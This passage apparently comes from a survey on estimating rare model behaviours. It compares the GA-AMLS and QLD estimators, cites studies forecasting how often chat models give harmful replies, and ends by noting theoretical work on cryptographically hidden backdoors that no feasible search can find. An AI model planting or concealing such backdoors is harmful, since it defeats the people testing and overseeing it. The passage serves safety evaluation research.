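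On the same small models, GA-AMLS usually had less bias than QLD, which tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities. QLD scored better when the measure penalised underestimates heavily, so a cautious tester might still prefer it. GA-AMLS relies on a simplified description of typical activations, and some of its estimates were far too low where that description was poor. The activations it tests, like the token mixtures in GBDA, may not correspond to any real text.

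These studies cover single output tokens and artificial inputs, so they are still far from estimating how often a large chat model would do something harmful. Parulekar and Liu describe two approaches that come closer. Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. Jones and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast the risk over a much larger number of prompts, much as Böhme extrapolates from a short fuzzing campaign to a longer one.

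Estimation may also be possible where search is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the output as random puts the probability of that hash at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Theoretical work has shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can exploit the same kind of difficulty to plant backdoors that no feasible search can find.
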